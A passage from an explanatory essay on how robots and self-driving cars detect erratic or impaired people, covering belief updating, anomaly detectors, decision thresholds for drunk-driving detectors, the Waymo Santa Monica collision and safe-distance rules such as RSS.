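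A robot can also widen its predictions based on how wrong they tend to be, a technique called conformal prediction. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) simulates how people would respond to the robot's planned route, measures the errors in the robot's predictions of them, and adds a safety margin based on those errors. If the simulated people all walked sensibly, the margin would be too small for a drunk person.

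### One step off the kerb

A single observation can sharply lower the car's confidence that the pedestrian at the kerb will behave as predicted. As before, waiting is worth 0 to her and stepping out is worth −2. Suppose the car considers only two values of β, 3 and 0.1, and initially treats them as equally likely. She has a 0.25 percent chance of stepping out at β = 3 and a 45 percent chance at β = 0.1, so stepping out is 182 times as likely under the low value. If she steps into the road, the probability of the low value rises from 50 percent to about 99.5 percent.

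If she then steps back and waits, the car regains confidence more slowly. Waiting has a 99.75 percent chance at β = 3 and a 55 percent chance at β = 0.1, so each observation of her waiting favours the high value by a factor of only 1.8. It takes nine in a row to bring the probability of the low value back below 50 percent. If the car observes her every half second, it loses confidence after one observation and needs four and a half seconds to regain it.

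A good model makes ordinary behaviour nearly certain, but a bad model often predicts it too, so ordinary behaviour is weak evidence about which model is right. Behaviour that the good model almost ruled out is much stronger evidence. This asymmetry comes from the probabilities, not from a deliberate safety margin, but it is mostly convenient for a self-driving car, because slowing down for a harmless person usually does much less harm than hitting somebody.

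But the car also becomes very sensitive to errors in its own sensors. If the tracking software wrongly reports a step once in every 100 observations, someone standing still will seem to step out about once every 50 seconds. A designer can include this error rate in the formula, but one reported step would still raise the low value to about 97 percent. It is better for the car to take another reading a fraction of a second later, before braking hard.

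A long period of normal behaviour causes the opposite problem. Suppose the pedestrian waits for ten seconds, or twenty observations, before she steps out. By then the evidence for the high value is so strong that her step raises the probability of the low value to only about 0.1 percent. The car's model therefore still predicts almost no chance that she will take another step, even though the car has just detected her walking into the road.

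To avoid this, Fisac and colleagues give older observations less weight, because a person's behaviour can change. Between updates, the robot moves its probabilities slightly towards an even split. Suppose each move mixes 95 percent of the old probabilities with 5 percent of an even split. The low value then never falls below about 3 percent, however long the pedestrian waits, and if she then steps out, it rises to 91 percent. In the original example, where she stepped out straight away, the car now regains confidence after five observations of waiting instead of nine.

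Forgetting faster also has a drawback. If a drunk woman lurches into the road, steps back and sways at the kerb for three seconds, this car will go back to predicting that she will wait. Lu and colleagues' robot forgets even more abruptly, because it resets its beliefs about a person whenever they leave a destination. How fast a machine should forget depends on how long the cause is likely to last. Someone may look up from a phone within seconds, but alcohol takes hours to wear off, so it may be worth keeping a second record that fades more slowly.

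### How long detection takes

Detection was almost immediate in the first kerb example because stepping into the road is clear evidence. Bajcsy, Siththaranjan and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Human Models that Adapt Online*, calculated how long detection takes when the evidence is less clear. They treat the robot's belief as the state of a system and the person's movements as the input that changes it. They then use control theory to find the shortest and longest times the belief could take to reach a chosen level.

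Bajcsy and colleagues analysed a simulated bookshop in which a robot expects a pedestrian to walk to the door. The robot starts by giving 50 percent probability each to β = 1, meaning that its model explains her behaviour, and β = 0, meaning that it does not. It observes her about every 0.45 seconds. They calculated that the soonest it could become 90 percent sure that β is 0 was between 0.9 and 2.72 seconds, or two to six observations, depending on where she started.

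Those are best cases, which assume that she moves in whatever way reveals the error soonest. A real person has no reason to do that. The layout of the room also matters. On the open floor near the door, she can walk directly away from the door, which is strong evidence that she is not heading there. In a cramped corner, somebody going to the door might also make any move she can make.

Detection also takes longer if the robot starts out very confident in its model. This is awkward for designers because high initial confidence is reasonable, given that most people behave predictably.

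A car at 30 mph travels 12 metres in 0.9 seconds and 36 metres in 2.72 seconds. The man in the opening example stepped off the kerb 40 metres ahead. A car makes observations far more often than the bookshop robot, so it might detect a problem sooner, but readings taken a few milliseconds apart contain mostly the same evidence. Bajcsy and colleagues advise designers to make robots replan at intervals shorter than the best-case detection time, and to make them take more care around people in confined spaces.

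The way a person moves can also delay the robot in working out what they are doing. In another simulation, a robot had to work out which of two places in a living room somebody was walking to. The researchers calculated that a zigzag would leave it uncertain for longest, because each swing to one side cancels out the evidence from the swing before. A drunk man weaving across a car park may have the same effect without meaning to. This simulation was about guessing destinations, though, and a robot that also tracked its confidence might respond to the weaving by leaving more room.

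A planner that ignores these delays can cause a crash. Bajcsy and colleagues simulated a driverless car turning left at a junction while an oncoming car might either go straight on or turn. The driverless car prepared for both possibilities at first, then committed to the more likely one. When it started out favouring neither possibility and committed after a third of a second, the closest distance between the cars averaged −0.76 metres, where a negative number means a collision.

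When the car instead waited for the longest time it might need to become 90 percent sure, the average gap was 0.55 metres. It also ended closer to its destination than a car that prepared for both possibilities throughout, at 3.4 metres away instead of 6.9.

But the calculation of the "longest time" assumed a fairly sensible driver. It excluded any action the model rated less than 27 percent likely, and a driver who is drunk or having a stroke may well take one of those actions. Allowing every possible action would cover such drivers but could also make the car wait far too long.

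### Detectors for other road users

Many trajectory predictors are neural networks with no β to adjust. Researchers can instead train a network on ordinary traffic and raise an alarm when its predictions no longer match what road users do.

Guo and Su (2025), in *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles*, do this with an established method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. After every prediction, the car updates a running total:

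new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + ln(P(error, if the predictor is failing) ÷ P(error, if it is working))]

The alarm goes off when the total passes a threshold. In the kerb example, where the low β represents a failing predictor, a step would add 5.2 to the total and a wait would subtract 0.6. Since the total can't go below zero, long periods of normal behaviour don't delay the alarm. Stepping out after a ten-second wait would add the same 5.2 as stepping out straight away.

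Guo and Su also adapt the threshold to the traffic. They found that prediction errors fall into a low group and a high group, so an error that is routine at a busy junction could be a warning sign on an open road. In simulations where errors tended to stay in the same group for a while, their version detected a change after 11.2 steps on average, compared with 18.7 for ordinary CUSUM at the same level of false alarms.

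The delay also depends on what information the detector has in advance. It averaged 8.2 steps when the researchers gave the detector the exact pattern of errors to expect after the change, and 12.4 when they didn't. Both delays are around one second at ten steps a second, but they would be about four and six seconds at two steps a second, as in the kerb example. A lower threshold would shorten the delay but cause more false alarms.

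*An Expert Ensemble for Detecting Anomalous Scenes, Interactions, and Behaviors* (Ji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) combines three detectors that work from dashboard video. A scene detector looks for unusual images, an interaction detector looks for unusual relative motion between two road users, and a behaviour detector checks whether each road user is moving predictably. The behaviour detector compares several predictions, made at different times, of where a person will be at a given later moment. Large disagreements suggest that the person has done something unexpected in the meantime.

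*Anomalous Decision Discovery using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bastola, Pesé and colleagues, 2025) starts from what drivers seem to be trying to achieve. Inverse reinforcement learning works out a reward from examples of behaviour. The system learns a reward from simulated drives ranked from worst to best, then learns to predict from part of a drive whether it will end in a crash or off the road. This is meant to also detect odd driving that nobody has labelled.

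Two other papers use an isolation forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random and treats points that separate quickly from the rest as abnormal. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models* (Lyu, Fu and Bayen, 2026) applies it to errors in predicting the paths of groups of up to seven vehicles. *Unsupervised Learning for Detection of Rare Driving Scenarios* (Le, Manhardt and colleagues, 2025) applies a version of it to summaries of speed, lane keeping, weather and collision risk.

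The table gives each detector's main result. For two of them, this is the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen abnormal case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

| Detector | Test data | What counted as abnormal | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | 1,490 real dashboard videos | Crashes and loss of control, from the moment they became inevitable | AUC of 0.75 |
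| Bastola and colleagues | Over 14,000 simulated drives | Zigzagging, hard braking, sharp turns, straddling lanes and tailgating, as defined by rules | AUC of 0.90 |
| Guo and Su | Three sets of real road recordings | Tracks that the researchers altered to cause prediction errors | Detection in 8.2 to 12.4 steps |
| Lyu and colleagues | 28,982 five-second scenes from one stretch of US freeway | Large prediction errors, with no labels | 388 scenes that two simpler methods missed |
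| Le and colleagues | 100 hours of test drives in Europe | Rules about speed changes, weather and collision risk | 84 of the 100 highest-scoring events matched the rules |

The 0.90 and the 0.75 are hard to compare because the two detectors had very different tasks. Bastola and colleagues used simple rules to decide which simulated drives were abnormal, while Ji and colleagues used real incidents filmed by many different cameras. Other papers use the word "anomaly" differently. *Graph Enhanced Trajectory Anomaly Detection* (2025), for example, tests a detector on detours from usual routes and deliberately leaves out erratic driving.

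Bastola and colleagues' figures for accuracy, precision and recall imply that about 44 percent of the test drives were abnormal, and that the detector flagged about 23 percent of the normal ones. On real roads, where abnormal driving is much rarer, most of its alarms would be false. The detector also did slightly better when the researchers randomly blanked out some of the simulated laser readings. This is another reason not to expect the same score with a real sensor.

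This detector uses the sensor readings and control actions of the vehicle it is judging, which nearby cars do not have. Le and colleagues' data also come mostly from the recording car. Both methods may be better suited to a car checking its own driving than to one watching for a drunk driver ahead.

Ji and colleagues' video detector was worse at detecting incidents that involved only other road users (AUC 0.71) than those that involved the car with the camera (AUC 0.78). It also did poorly on cars drifting slowly into each other, which a drowsy driver might well cause. The researchers counted a video as abnormal only once the accident was inevitable, so even a perfect score would not show that a car could recognise a dangerous driver early enough to keep away.

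Their test was stricter than many earlier ones, though. Other researchers often rescaled the scores within each video so that the highest was always 1. This relies on the fact that every video contains an incident, but a car on the road has no such information about the next ten seconds.

Abnormal driving is not necessarily dangerous. Lyu and colleagues describe their scores as measures of deviation from normal driving, not of risk. Vehicles tended to come closer to colliding in scenes with higher scores, but the correlation between the score and the shortest time to collision was only −0.24, where −1 would be a perfect inverse correlation. Some of the extra scenes they found still look worth detecting. In one, a car drifted sideways and made the driver behind brake sharply, although the time to collision never fell low enough to trigger a conventional alarm.

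### Why the prediction failed

None of these methods can reliably identify why a prediction failed. A woman avoiding spilt coffee can move the same way as a woman too drunk to walk straight, and the quadcopter will lower its confidence in its model in both cases. Bad weather or a failing sensor could also set off Guo and Su's alarm.

Lyu and colleagues found a group of scenes in which vehicles drifted sideways at a steady speed, and suggest the drift may indicate inattention. That is plausible, but their data cover only how the vehicles moved, and a gust of wind could produce much the same track.

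Fisac and colleagues note that a robot can consider specific explanations alongside β, for example that a driver is distracted, cautious or aggressive, and update them all together. This works only if the explanations predict different behaviour. Suppose a person has a 45 percent chance of sidestepping whether they are avoiding a spill or drunk. Seeing them sidestep, even a hundred times, would not change the relative odds of the two explanations, so the robot's conclusion would depend entirely on the odds its designer chose at the start.

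A robot that works in the same building all day could quite easily keep a record of where people swerve, which might help it tell whether the cause is the floor or the person. If five people in a row swerve at the same spot, the cause is probably the floor, but if one person swerves everywhere, it probably lies with that person. Even then, the record would show only that the person walks unusually, which could be equally true of a drunk man and a man with cerebral palsy.

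A self-driving car can be right to slow down whatever caused the unexpected behavior, as with the Chevrolet's swerve in San Antonio, but it needs much stronger evidence of the cause before it calls the police.

Impaired people can also behave as predicted. A driver who has fallen asleep on a straight road may hold his speed and lane for several seconds, and a following car's confidence in its model of him rises the whole time. The first sign of trouble may come only when the road bends or the traffic ahead slows, and the car then needs more time to detect it. A car can use a camera to check whether its own driver is awake, but it usually has no such view of other drivers.

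## How strong a response the evidence justifies

How much evidence a machine needs before it responds depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. If a self-driving car slows down for a man who turns out to be sober, its passenger loses a second or two, but if it calls the police about him, it could ruin his evening or do him much greater harm.

### The threshold rule

Suppose a machine puts the probability that somebody is impaired at p, a false alarm costs F and a miss costs M. If correct decisions cost nothing, responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and doing nothing has an expected cost of p × M. Responding is the better choice when

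p > F ÷ (F + M)

If, to use invented numbers, failing to respond to an impaired person does 1,000 units of harm, slowing down for an unimpaired person does 1, and forcing an unimpaired driver to stop does 200, then slowing down is worthwhile when the probability of impairment is above 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1 percent. Forcing a stop is worthwhile when it is above 200 ÷ 1,200, or about 17 percent.

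Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, worked out a version of this rule for doctors choosing whether to treat a patient, test further or do nothing. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine through intuitive weighing* describes two extremes: doctors may treat malaria when it isn't very probable, because it kills quickly, but they want to be almost certain of lung cancer before they start chemotherapy.

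In the earlier example, 1 percent of pedestrians on the street are drunk at eleven at night. That is ten times the rule's 0.1 percent threshold for slowing down, so the car should slow down for everyone there, even before anyone stumbles. A low speed limit outside a row of bars does much the same thing. The average American driver is drunk on about 0.06 percent of trips, which is just below the threshold.

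These costs are invented, so the thresholds could be wrong. If slowing down actually costs 10, its threshold rises to 1 percent, and the car should still slow down for the man who stumbled, who had a 23 percent chance of being drunk. But if a forced stop costs 2,000, its threshold rises from 17 to 67 percent. A designer can therefore use rough cost estimates for mild responses but needs good ones for severe responses.

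### What a miss costs

The figure of 1,000 holds only if responding would have prevented all the harm, which is rarely true. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) defines the benefit of a treatment as the difference it makes to someone who has the disease. The harm from a miss is the loss of that benefit, so it depends on how much the response would have helped.

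A milder response doesn't always need less evidence. A drunk driver may ignore a chime, for example. If the chime prevents only 1 percent of the harm, failing to sound it for a drunk driver allows 10 units of harm. If annoying a sober driver counts as 3 units of harm, the chime is justified only if the probability that the driver is drunk exceeds 3 ÷ 13, or about 23 percent. That threshold is higher than the one for the forced stop.

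The threshold also changes when the machine has several options. Suppose the car can limit its speed, which places a burden of 50 on a sober driver and prevents 60 percent of the harm from a drunk one. Limiting speed is better than doing nothing when the chance that the driver is drunk is above about 8 percent. The forced stop is better than limiting speed only above 27 percent, because it burdens a sober driver more and the only additional harm it prevents is what would remain at low speed. If the car compared each response only with doing nothing, it would stop people too readily.

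Correct alarms can be costly too. A forced stop leaves a drunk driver stranded, perhaps in the path of other cars. When a response does the same harm to everyone, impaired or not, the formula becomes

p > harm done by the response ÷ harm it prevents

If the harm is 200 for everyone, the threshold for choosing the forced stop over doing nothing rises from 17 to 20 percent. If the stop also prevents only 80 percent of that harm, the threshold rises to 25 percent.

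Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting an outcome twice, which happens when doctors define a disease by the event that the treatment is meant to prevent. A car's designer could easily make a related mistake. If p is the probability that a driver is drunk, the harm assigned to a miss should be an average over all drunk trips, most of which end safely. The American figures imply roughly one death for every 10,000 drunk trips, so counting each miss as a death would overstate the harm by a factor of about 10,000. If p is the probability of a fatal crash, as it might be for a detector that predicts crashes directly, the designer should use the full harm of a death.

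Some responses don't require an estimate of impairment. Automatic emergency braking, for example, depends only on the probability of a collision. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), the carmakers' trade association, points out that such braking works regardless of why the driver is about to hit something.

### What base rates do to a very good detector

The American government has published enough figures to apply the rule to a real proposal to legally require new cars to detect drunk drivers. With 99.9 percent accuracy, the detector in the earlier calculation would catch nearly all of the 127 million drunk trips a year but would also flag 227 million sober ones, so only about 36 percent of its alarms would be right.

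Measuring the detector's accuracy takes two figures, sensitivity (the share of drunk trips it catches) and specificity (the share of sober trips it lets through). So few drivers are drunk that a device that never raised an alarm would be right on 99.94 percent of trips, so a single figure for overall accuracy would be useless.

Both inputs are rough. The 227 billion trips come from the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey* (2023), which asked about 5,100 people a year what driving they had done the day before, then scaled up the answers for 2022. The 127 million drunk trips are for 2020, the first year of the pandemic. The CDC, the US public health agency, now puts that year's figure at 125 million. It asks people how often in the past 30 days they have driven after "perhaps too much to drink" and multiplies the answers by twelve. Because the survey doesn't measure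 alcohol, some of the drivers it counts were probably under the legal limit, and some who were over it may have felt fine and answered zero.

NHTSA's estimate is much lower, at millions to tens of millions of false alarms and misses combined, but NHTSA may have assumed that only new cars would have the detector. In the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *American Driving Survey 2023* (2024), cars aged five to nine years made 33 percent of trips, the largest share of any age group, so newer cars made a smaller share. If one trip in twenty were in a car with the detector, there would be about 11 million false alarms a year. Even if every car less than five years old had the detector, there would be fewer than about 75 million.

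The errors might also mostly involve people who have drunk alcohol, since a breath sensor is more likely to confuse a level of 0.07 with 0.08 than to find alcohol where there is none. If one legal trip in twenty follows a drink (an invented figure) and the detector errs only on those trips, this also gives about 11 million false alarms. NHTSA may have assumed either possibility, or neither.

### Whether so many false alarms are too many

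A detector whose alarms are right only 36 percent of the time can still justify keeping a driver off the road, because the threshold rule doesn't require most alarms to be right. NHTSA values the deaths from drunk driving in 2023 at about $165 billion, using $14.1 million per death and leaving out deaths that alcohol did not cause. Spread over 127 million drunk trips, that is about $1,300 per trip. If wrongly keeping a sober driver off the road costs $50, another invented figure, the threshold is 50 ÷ 1,350, or just under 4 percent, well below the detector's 36 percent.

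The total can also be turned round to find the highest cost per false alarm at which the detector would still be worthwhile:

| Sensitivity and specificity | False alarms a year | Highest worthwhile cost per false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9 percent | 227 million | About $730 |
| 99 percent | 2.3 billion | About $70 |
| 95 percent | 11.3 billion | About $14 |

A detector that is 99.9 percent accurate would raise about 19,000 false alarms for every life saved. That might be a reasonable trade if a false alarm means a minute's delay and a second test, but at 95 percent accuracy, the detector's benefits would probably be worth less than the taxi fares of the people it wrongly flagged.

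These break-even costs barely depend on the number of drunk trips, which is an uncertain estimate. If there were three times as many trips, each would be a third as deadly on average, because the number of deaths would be the same. The calculation overstates the detector's benefit by assuming that every car has one and that everyone it catches stays off the road, but it also leaves out the benefit of preventing injuries.

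People who argue about the requirement tend to stress different errors. Mothers Against Drunk Driving's fact sheet *HALT Drunk Driving Law* (2026) cites an insurance industry institute's estimate that the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. That is about four fifths of the drunk-driving deaths in 2023, so saving that many would require nearly every car to have a detector that seldom failed. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that people who haven't been drinking make the vast majority of trips and may not tolerate an occasional false alarm. The Alliance has a stake in the matter, because its members would have to build the detectors and deal with angry customers, but the arithmetic supports its point that specificity matters a great deal.

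### Checking again before acting

A machine can often look for more evidence before it decides. Pauker and Kassirer derive two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a disease. Below the lower one, the doctor should leave the patient untreated, and above the upper one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test first and act on the result.

Take the forced stop again, with the original costs of 200 and 1,000. Suppose a second check is right 90 percent of the time about both drunk and sober drivers, and costs 5 in delay and annoyance. Checking first then has an expected cost of

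5 + 0.1 × 1,000 × p + 0.1 × 200 × (1 − p)

Checking again has a lower expected loss than doing nothing when the probability that the driver is drunk is above about 3 percent, and a lower expected loss than stopping the driver immediately when that probability is below about 63 percent. So a car that estimates a 36 percent chance that its driver is drunk should check again, even though that is well above the basic threshold of 17 percent.

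A second positive result would raise the probability from 36 to 83 percent if the two checks made their errors independently, but they might not. A coat soaked in beer could mislead a breath sensor twice, and a lasting disability can cause repeated stumbles. In a 2024 request for public comments, NHTSA raised the idea of combining different kinds of evidence. A sensor that detected even a little alcohol would switch on a second system, which would check the driver's gaze and lane keeping for signs of impairment. Hand sanitiser might set off the first system but shouldn't affect the second.

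The same document suggests starting with drivers at 0.15 or above, where alcohol sensors could be more accurate. This seems sensible because drivers that drunk are involved in about two thirds of drunk-driving deaths, and a sensor is much less likely to mistake a sober person for one of them.

Checking takes time, though, and a drunk driver may crash in the meantime. If the delay adds 150 to the expected harm when the driver is drunk, the upper threshold falls from 63 to 41 percent. The carmakers argue that a car may need to detect persistent signs of impairment before it takes control, and by then it may have been moving for some time. A detector that works before the car sets off avoids this problem, because the car can stay parked during the check.

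Thresholds also change as a situation develops. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* notes that withholding treatment does more harm when a patient is severely ill, and that the threshold for treating a patient changes as their condition does. A car should likewise recalculate its threshold as its speed and the traffic change. It would reach the man who steps off the kerb forty metres ahead in about three seconds at 30 mph, or about six at 15 mph. Slowing down reduces the danger and gives the car more time to gather information, which is a good reason to do it on weak evidence.

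### The responses compared

The table applies this reasoning to the main responses. The last column is a judgement, because nobody has measured most of the costs.

| Response | Intrusiveness | Reversibility | Who bears the cost of a false alarm | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down or leave more room | Very low | Complete within seconds | Passengers and traffic behind | Any sign that predictions are failing, whatever the cause |
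| Sound a warning | Low, but annoying if frequent | High, unless it startles someone | The person warned and people nearby | Signs of something a warning can change, such as inattention |
| Call a relative or remote operator | Moderate | Partial, since it reveals private information | The person observed and whoever answers | Signs that persist, or a request for help |
| Call the police | High | Very low | The person reported | Specific signs of danger, preferably checked by a human |
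| Refuse to start the car | High | Good with a quick retest, poor in an emergency | The driver and anyone relying on them | A direct measurement and an independent second check |
| Limit the car's speed | Moderate to high | Good | The driver and traffic behind | Repeated signs of impairment |
| Pull over | High | Fairly good | Everyone in the car | Strong signs of impairment and a clear route to a safe place |
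| Stop in the lane | High | None if another vehicle hits the car | Everyone in the car and traffic behind | An unresponsive driver and nowhere safer to stop |
| Brake to avoid an imminent crash | High, but brief | Good, unless a car behind hits it | Everyone in the car and traffic behind | A very likely collision, with no need to detect impairment |
| Keep a front door locked | High | Good after a few minutes, poor in a fire | The person inside | Evidence of danger from going out now, beyond a diagnosis |

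How reversible a response is depends on the circumstances. NHTSA gives the example of a camper who has been drinking and has to drive away from a wildfire. It also asks whether people whose cars won't start might walk home in the road or be stranded at night. An emergency override, perhaps one that limits speed, would help the camper. But the car can't verify that there is a fire, as the carmakers point out, so any drunk driver could use the override.

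A detector can encourage some of the behaviour it is supposed to prevent. In a 2024 report to Congress, NHTSA worries that an alert about looking away from the road could lead drivers to think any shorter glance is fine. Similarly, someone who has had three drinks might take the fact that their car starts normally as proof that they are safe to drive. A designer who counts only false alarms and misses will overlook this effect.

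### When the total is not enough

The threshold rule adds up the harms to everyone as if they all fell on one person. But a patient who takes an unnecessary drug at least does so to protect himself, while a sober driver whose car won't start is burdened mostly to protect other people, including drunk drivers.

The 227 million false alarms a year would probably fall disproportionately on some drivers. A driver whose face or breath the sensor misreads on Monday may have the same trouble on Tuesday, and some groups could suffer far more than others. This would be much less fair than an even spread over the country's 258 million drivers, which would give each of them a little under one false alarm a year and which most people might accept in return for safer roads. A manufacturer could reduce the unfairness by paying for a taxi after every false alarm, or by having a person available to review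 the decision immediately.

Drivers annoyed by false alarms may also disable the detector, which leads to misses later. In a study for the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Safety Seminar* (2025), support for the technology fell from 87 to 76 percent as people learned more about it, and strong support fell from 62 to 36 percent. This industry study measured opinions, so it doesn't show how many people would tamper with their cars. Still, designers should count likely tampering among the harms of a false alarm.

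A more serious objection is that interfering with a person can wrong them even when the total benefit exceeds the total harm. Suppose a security robot in a shopping centre sees a man swaying. Having him removed would make 500 shoppers slightly more comfortable, a benefit of 1 unit each, and would harm him by 300 units. The benefit exceeds the harm even if the robot is certain that he is ill and harmless. Better evidence can't fix this, because the robot has made no mistake about him. The designer has to exclude the response or refuse to count that sort of benefit.

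One way to keep the rule is to give more weight to the harm a response does. Djulbegovic and colleagues include such a weight to reflect a patient's own values. In the version of the formula where everyone suffers the harm, weighting the harm of the forced stop by 3 raises its threshold from 20 to 60 percent. A weight of 5 raises it to 100 percent, so no amount of evidence could justify the stop.

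Someone still has to decide how much weight to give each harm. A patient can reasonably decide how to weigh a disease against the side effects of treatment, because they bear both. It isn't reasonable to leave the decision to a drunk driver, because about four in ten of the people killed in drunk-driving crashes are someone other than the drunk driver. The man with dementia who wants to go out at two in the morning is closer to the patient, since most of the danger is to him. If he can understand and weigh that danger, the robot should use his weights, even if his family would choose different ones.

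## Keeping clear of erratic drivers and pedestrians

A car can slow down and leave more room as soon as its predictions about a driver or pedestrian start to fail, because neither step requires much evidence. How much it should slow down and how much room it should leave depend largely on its brakes.

### How far a car takes to stop

A car keeps moving at full speed while its software reacts, and only then does it start to slow:

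stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Suppose a car reacts in 0.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. It stops in about 7.5 metres from 25 km/h (16 mph) and 15.8 metres from 40 km/h (25 mph). If somebody steps out 10 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time and the faster one hits them at about 30 km/h.

| Speed when the person steps out | Stopping distance | Speed on reaching a person 10 metres ahead |
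|---|---|---|
| 25 km/h | 7.5 m | Stops in time |
| 30 km/h | Just under 10 m | Stops with about 5 cm to spare |
| 35 km/h | 12.7 m | 21 km/h |
| 40 km/h | 15.8 m | 30 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 23.0 m | 45 km/h |

If a car travelling at 30 km/h can just stop in time, the same car travelling at 35 km/h would collide at 21 km/h. A braking car loses most of its speed in the last few metres, so a car that is slightly short of stopping distance is still moving quite fast when it hits.

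Quicker reactions only partly make up for this. If the car at 40 km/h braked the instant the person appeared, it would still hit them at about 7 km/h. With a drunk man or a small child, the first odd movement is often the step into the road, so the car's speed before that step matters a great deal.

### The collision in Santa Monica

The Waymo car that hit a child in Santa Monica in January 2026 reacted quickly, and the argument since then has been about its speed beforehand. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (NTSB, 2026) is the fullest official account of the crash, though it is preliminary. At about 8:30 on a school morning, the car dropped off a passenger outside an elementary school, turned left and drove north, empty, at 17 mph. Five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth, went round to its front and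 crossed quickly behind the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The front right corner of the Waymo hit her. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) opened a second federal investigation after a Waymo car hit a girl near a school. The speed limit was 25 mph where the car hit her, but it had been 15 mph about 40 feet earlier. The agency is examining whether the car showed appropriate caution given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, federal records show one earlier case of a Waymo making contact with a child.

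Waymo says its car began to brake as soon as the girl started to emerge, and slowed to under 6 mph. According to the company's model, a fully attentive human driver starting from the same speed would have hit her at about 14 mph. If both braked at 6 m/s², the human would have started braking about a third of a second later than the car.

Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, objects in *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?* that this comparison begins too late. Koopman points out that the model measures how a driver responds once the child is visible, but not whether a careful driver would already have slowed down, with school drop-off under way and cars blocking the view. Koopman adds in Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026) that young drivers have quicker reflexes than old ones but much worse safety records.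 Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, told Axios that Waymo should release the video.

By a rough calculation from Waymo's own figures, the car would have stopped before it reached her if it had been doing 15 mph instead of 17 mph and had reacted and braked in the same way from the same place. Under steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over every metre. Slowing from 17 mph to 6 mph reduces the square by 17² − 6² = 253, which is more than the 15² = 225 needed to stop from 15 mph. This assumes Waymo's rounded speeds are exact, and she could still have run into the stationary car.

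Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the 15 mph limit moments before the crash. At a steady 17 mph, it would have left the 15 mph zone about a second and a half before reaching the pedestrian. But it had recently pulled away from a stop sign and may still have been speeding up, and the NTSB's preliminary account does not give its speed inside that zone.

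Waymo's comparison is decent evidence that its car brakes better than an attentive human in an emergency, but it provides no evidence that 17 mph was the right speed. The critics have the better argument about speed, because children commonly run out between cars outside a school in the morning.

### Three ways to decide how much room to leave

To choose a speed before anyone has done anything odd, a robot needs a rule about what people might do. Roboticists use three main kinds of rule, which differ greatly in how well they protect against someone who is drunk.

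A chance constraint keeps the predicted probability of a collision below a set limit, such as the 1 percent used in the quadcopter experiments. Fisac and colleagues leave the figure to the designer. One percent may be fine for a small drone flying at no more than 0.25 metres per second, but a car with a 1 percent risk of hitting each pedestrian it passed would hit one in every hundred. A car's limit has to be thousands of times lower, and the model must then correctly predict behaviour that rarely appears in its data.

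The collision probability also depends on the car's model of the person. A car could meet a 1 percent limit by its own calculation and still be very likely to hit the drunk man at the kerb, because its model assigns almost no probability to a step he will probably take. Updating the car's confidence in its model helps, but only after he has done something unexpected.

A car using worst-case reachability works out every place a person could physically reach by each future moment, however unlikely, and keeps out of all of them. If the assumed top speed is right and the car's brakes and sensors work, this protects a drunk person exactly as well as a sober one.

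The price is easiest to see with somebody standing beside the road. Suppose he could start moving into the car's path at any moment. The car is safe if it can stop before reaching him whenever he could get there first, which means that

highest safe speed = 2 × deceleration × (time he needs to reach the car's path − car's reaction time)

The table uses the same brakes and reaction time as before and counts only collisions with the front of the car.

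| Assumed top speed of the person | Car passes 1.5 m away | Car passes 3 m away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m/s, a slow walk | 43 km/h | 108 km/h |
| 1.5 m/s, a brisk walk | 22 km/h | 65 km/h |
| 2 m/s, a jog | 11 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 3 m/s, a run | 0 | 22 km/h |

A man 1.5 metres away who can run at 3 m/s could reach the car within its half-second reaction time, so the rule forbids driving past him at any speed. If the car moves over another 1.5 metres, it can pass him at up to 22 km/h. When the next lane is empty, changing lanes is often better than braking for keeping clear of an unsteady person.

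The third kind of rule assumes that people will stay within reasonably foreseeable limits. The best-known example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or RSS, which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). Its rule for following another car is roughly

safe gap = distance covered while reacting + own braking distance − braking distance of the car in front

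The full version also allows for the car speeding up while it reacts. At 30 mph, if the car in front can brake at no more than 8 m/s², the gap is about 10.5 metres. If the driver in front is drunk and hits a parked lorry, his car stops almost instantly, which no braking limit allows for. The car behind needs nearly 22 metres to stop, so it hits his car at about 26 mph.

RSS is meant to guarantee that a car following its rules will not cause a crash, and that nobody would crash if everyone followed them. This guarantee is mainly about blame, so the passengers of a car that keeps its proper distance behind a drunk driver can still end up in a crash. RSS also requires a car to avoid a collision that somebody else is causing if it can do so without causing another, and to take care where its view is blocked.

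IEEE 2846, a technical standard from 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a developer's safety model must include about other road users, such as how hard a car might brake or how fast a pedestrian might move. It doesn't set values for them. As the table shows, a car can pass a person 1.5 metres away at 43 km/h if the developer assumes the person might move at a slow walk, but at only 11 km/h if the developer assumes a jog.

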